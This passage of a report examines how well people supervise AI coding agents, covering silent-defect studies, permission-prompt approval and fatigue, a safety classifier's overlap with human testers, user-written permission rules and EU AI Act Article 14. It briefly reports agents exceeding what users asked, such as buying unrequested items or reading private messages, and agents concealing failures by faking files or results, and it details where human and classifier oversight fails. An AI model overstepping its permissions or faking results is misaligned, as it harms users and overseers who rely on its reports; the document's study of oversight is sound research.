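Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether an obvious failure makes people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a single success relaxes people again, but the second group contained only six people. The drop is also too large for that explanation alone. People who had not yet seen an obvious failure in that round fixed 39% of silent defects, so fading alertness should have brought the rate back to about 39%, not down to 9%. The paper also gives a success rate of 40% for these 35 tasks, which would be 14 successes, while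 the separate counts add up to 13. One more success in the smaller group would double its rate. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

The study may overstate or understate how well people catch errors at work. Silent defects affected a third of the tasks, which would make people suspicious after the first round, and the functions were short. Participants also had no second task to do, a condition that made failures much easier to catch in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment. People who use agents at work often do something else while they wait, and one person the researchers interviewed before the study watched YouTube.

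### Permission prompts

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command that could do damage, so that a person can prevent a harmful action instead of finding it afterwards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives detailed figures on how people respond to these *permission prompts*. Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent, and published the figures in August to explain why software would now approve or block most actions in the user's place, so it had an interest in showing that the software does better than people.

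Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since a careful user would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. It also doesn't prove that they trusted the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily flawed, because a user can turn down a sound plan after deciding that they want something else.

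In an Anthropic coding study, 1,053 paid testers each faced one clearly dangerous command, and they stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. A software classifier that judges each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

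| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Testers stopped only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Fatigue is one explanation for the decline over a session. Another is that people who approve everything without reading get through more prompts.

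The classifier's 89% also does not measure how often it blocks harmless actions. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted. The article warned that the classifier was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes were high.

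Approving commands without reading them can be sensible when little is at stake. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reading each approval prompt takes five seconds. At the testers' catch rate, reading the prompts is worthwhile on average only if a dangerous command does more harm than losing about ten hours of work. Deleting a company's customer database would easily do that much harm, but overwriting a scratch file would not.

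Reading the approval prompt may not be enough to catch an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so a person would have to read it to make an informed choice.

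### More friction or fewer decisions?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of today's agents wears down the people who supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while monitoring the agent, and information arrives faster than they can absorb it. They therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is right if it passes its tests. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at the skills they need to judge it, as Bainbridge argued about earlier automation.

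Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of a feedback loop that Bainbridge's process plants did not have. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which make the next round of approvals even less careful. The loop is plausible, but they do not measure it.

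Their remedies include asking people to record their own view before seeing the AI's, planting errors, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the task without AI. They also want the agent's output reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from it. They argue that better explanations would not be enough, because explanations also need an attentive reader. The evidence for these remedies is mixed. Planting errors at least measures attention, but in the heart-sound trial, doctors who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer did no better.

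Others would ask people to make fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that a system which sends people 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. This result comes from a model, not a test on people. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent takes 500 actions, including 10 dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A person who has to approve them all stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% of those after that, or about 0.6 in total. If software picks out 50 actions for the person to review, including eight of the dangerous ones, the 17% rate applies to all eight and the person stops about 1.4.

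That is more than twice as many for a tenth of the prompts, but most of the dangerous actions still get through. Software that can pick out eight of the ten could prevent far more harm by blocking them itself. People are more useful for questions that the software can't answer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in its earlier tests, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, which the user is the best person to confirm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes ways to direct people's attention to such questions, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions.

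*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which fewer prompts did not help. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

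| How permissions worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Software approved some and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The software showed a prompt for each of the seven unrequested actions, so people in the second group had the same chance to block them as those in the first. The second group saw fewer harmless prompts in between but did no better. However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this was a weak test of fatigue.

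The rules did badly because people seldom used them to decide in advance. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" 81% of the time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had personally approved 133. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected. The people who would have refused may also have already chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. And some may have wanted the lounge pass, in which case approving it was not a mistake.

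These participants blocked a much larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts they saw described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Either difference could explain the gap.

### Article 14 and the objection to human oversight

European law relies on human supervision for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

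These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some in education and criminal justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. An agent that edits ordinary business software would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

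Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that the Act requires the company that provides the system to make people aware of this bias, although some of the causes, such as workload and incentives, come from the organisation that uses it. The Act does separately require that organisation to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system may require knowing what the right decision was.

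Awareness may not achieve much either, as the warned students in the Berlin experiment showed.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In Skitka's research, two-person crews made about as many errors as individuals, but those crews worked together. Separate checks might lead to fewer errors if neither person sees the other's answer or relies on the other to catch mistakes.

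Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight doesn't make a risky system acceptable. He examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they were based on little evidence that people can provide the oversight required. In one case he cites, London police officers judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American states often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants, and so detained more people. Requiring that people be free to overrule a machine doesn't ensure that they do so when it is wrong.

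His second objection is that such policies do harm even when the overseer does nothing. They let a government adopt a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead.

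Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee a machine well. The law students who reviewed court cases caught most of their assistant's errors, though they had quotations to check and a small set of legal requirements. Nobody could have known the result without testing it, which supports Green's demand for evidence. The need for testing also fits how *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight, which is by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person who approves 97% of prompts could be an excellent overseer or a useless one, and we could find out only by testing them with known errors.

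### What carries over from transcription and moderation

Researchers have studied how people correct transcripts and moderate posts for much longer than they have studied how people supervise AI agents. Some of the earlier findings apply to agents, but others depend on having a recording to check or being able to undo a mistake.

| Finding | Does it hold for agents? | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
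| Plausible errors are harder to catch than obvious ones | Yes, in one study | Participants missed most silent defects but readily noticed those that failed a check |
| People stop responding to frequent false alarms | Probably | Testers stopped fewer dangerous commands after many prompts |
| A machine can settle many cases without a person | Yes, for dangerous commands | The classifier blocked far more than testers did, in its maker's own test |
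| Rules written in advance can replace case-by-case decisions | Not in the one test | Users mostly chose "ask", then approved the action |
| A draft saves time only below some error rate | The reasoning holds, but the thresholds don't | One wrong character can spoil a whole program |
| A careful check against the source can find every error | Often not | There may be no recording to play, so the checker has to invent a test |
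| People can correct the output before it does harm | Only if they check before the agent acts | Nobody may be able to restore a deleted file |
| Evidence helps people more safely than a verdict does | Untested | People usually recognised a defect once they had evidence of it |

The break-even reasoning also applies to AI agents because it only compares how long two ways of working take. METR's programmers, for instance, lost time with AI in early 2025. But the 30% figure can't be reused, because code can fail even when almost all of its characters are correct. A single wrong symbol caused the error in the code that merged back-to-back classes, whereas a transcript with one wrong word in a hundred is still mostly usable.

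The finding about evidence may be the most useful one to test. Quoted passages helped fact-checkers without misleading them when the AI was wrong, while the programmers mainly struggled to produce evidence at all. Software could show which requirements the tests leave out, or run the charge and the refund and display the total. But an agent, unlike a speech recogniser, may also write the tests and the report on its own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by faking files or results. Evidence from the agent under review may therefore be less trustworthy than a quotation that someone can look up.

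Triage can hide the machine's mistakes in both content moderation and the supervision of AI agents. The Indian forums' filter, for example, hid its mistakes when it rejected real messages. A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, but if a classifier approves a harmful command, the user may not learn that the agent ran it until something breaks.

Nobody has measured how well people catch silent defects when an agent introduces only one per thousand tasks, or when one person supervises several agents at once. The longest sessions in these studies lasted hours, so they can't show whether months of accepting an agent's code make a programmer worse at reading it. Transcription is a poor guide here, because a captioner who corrects drafts all day still has to listen to every word.
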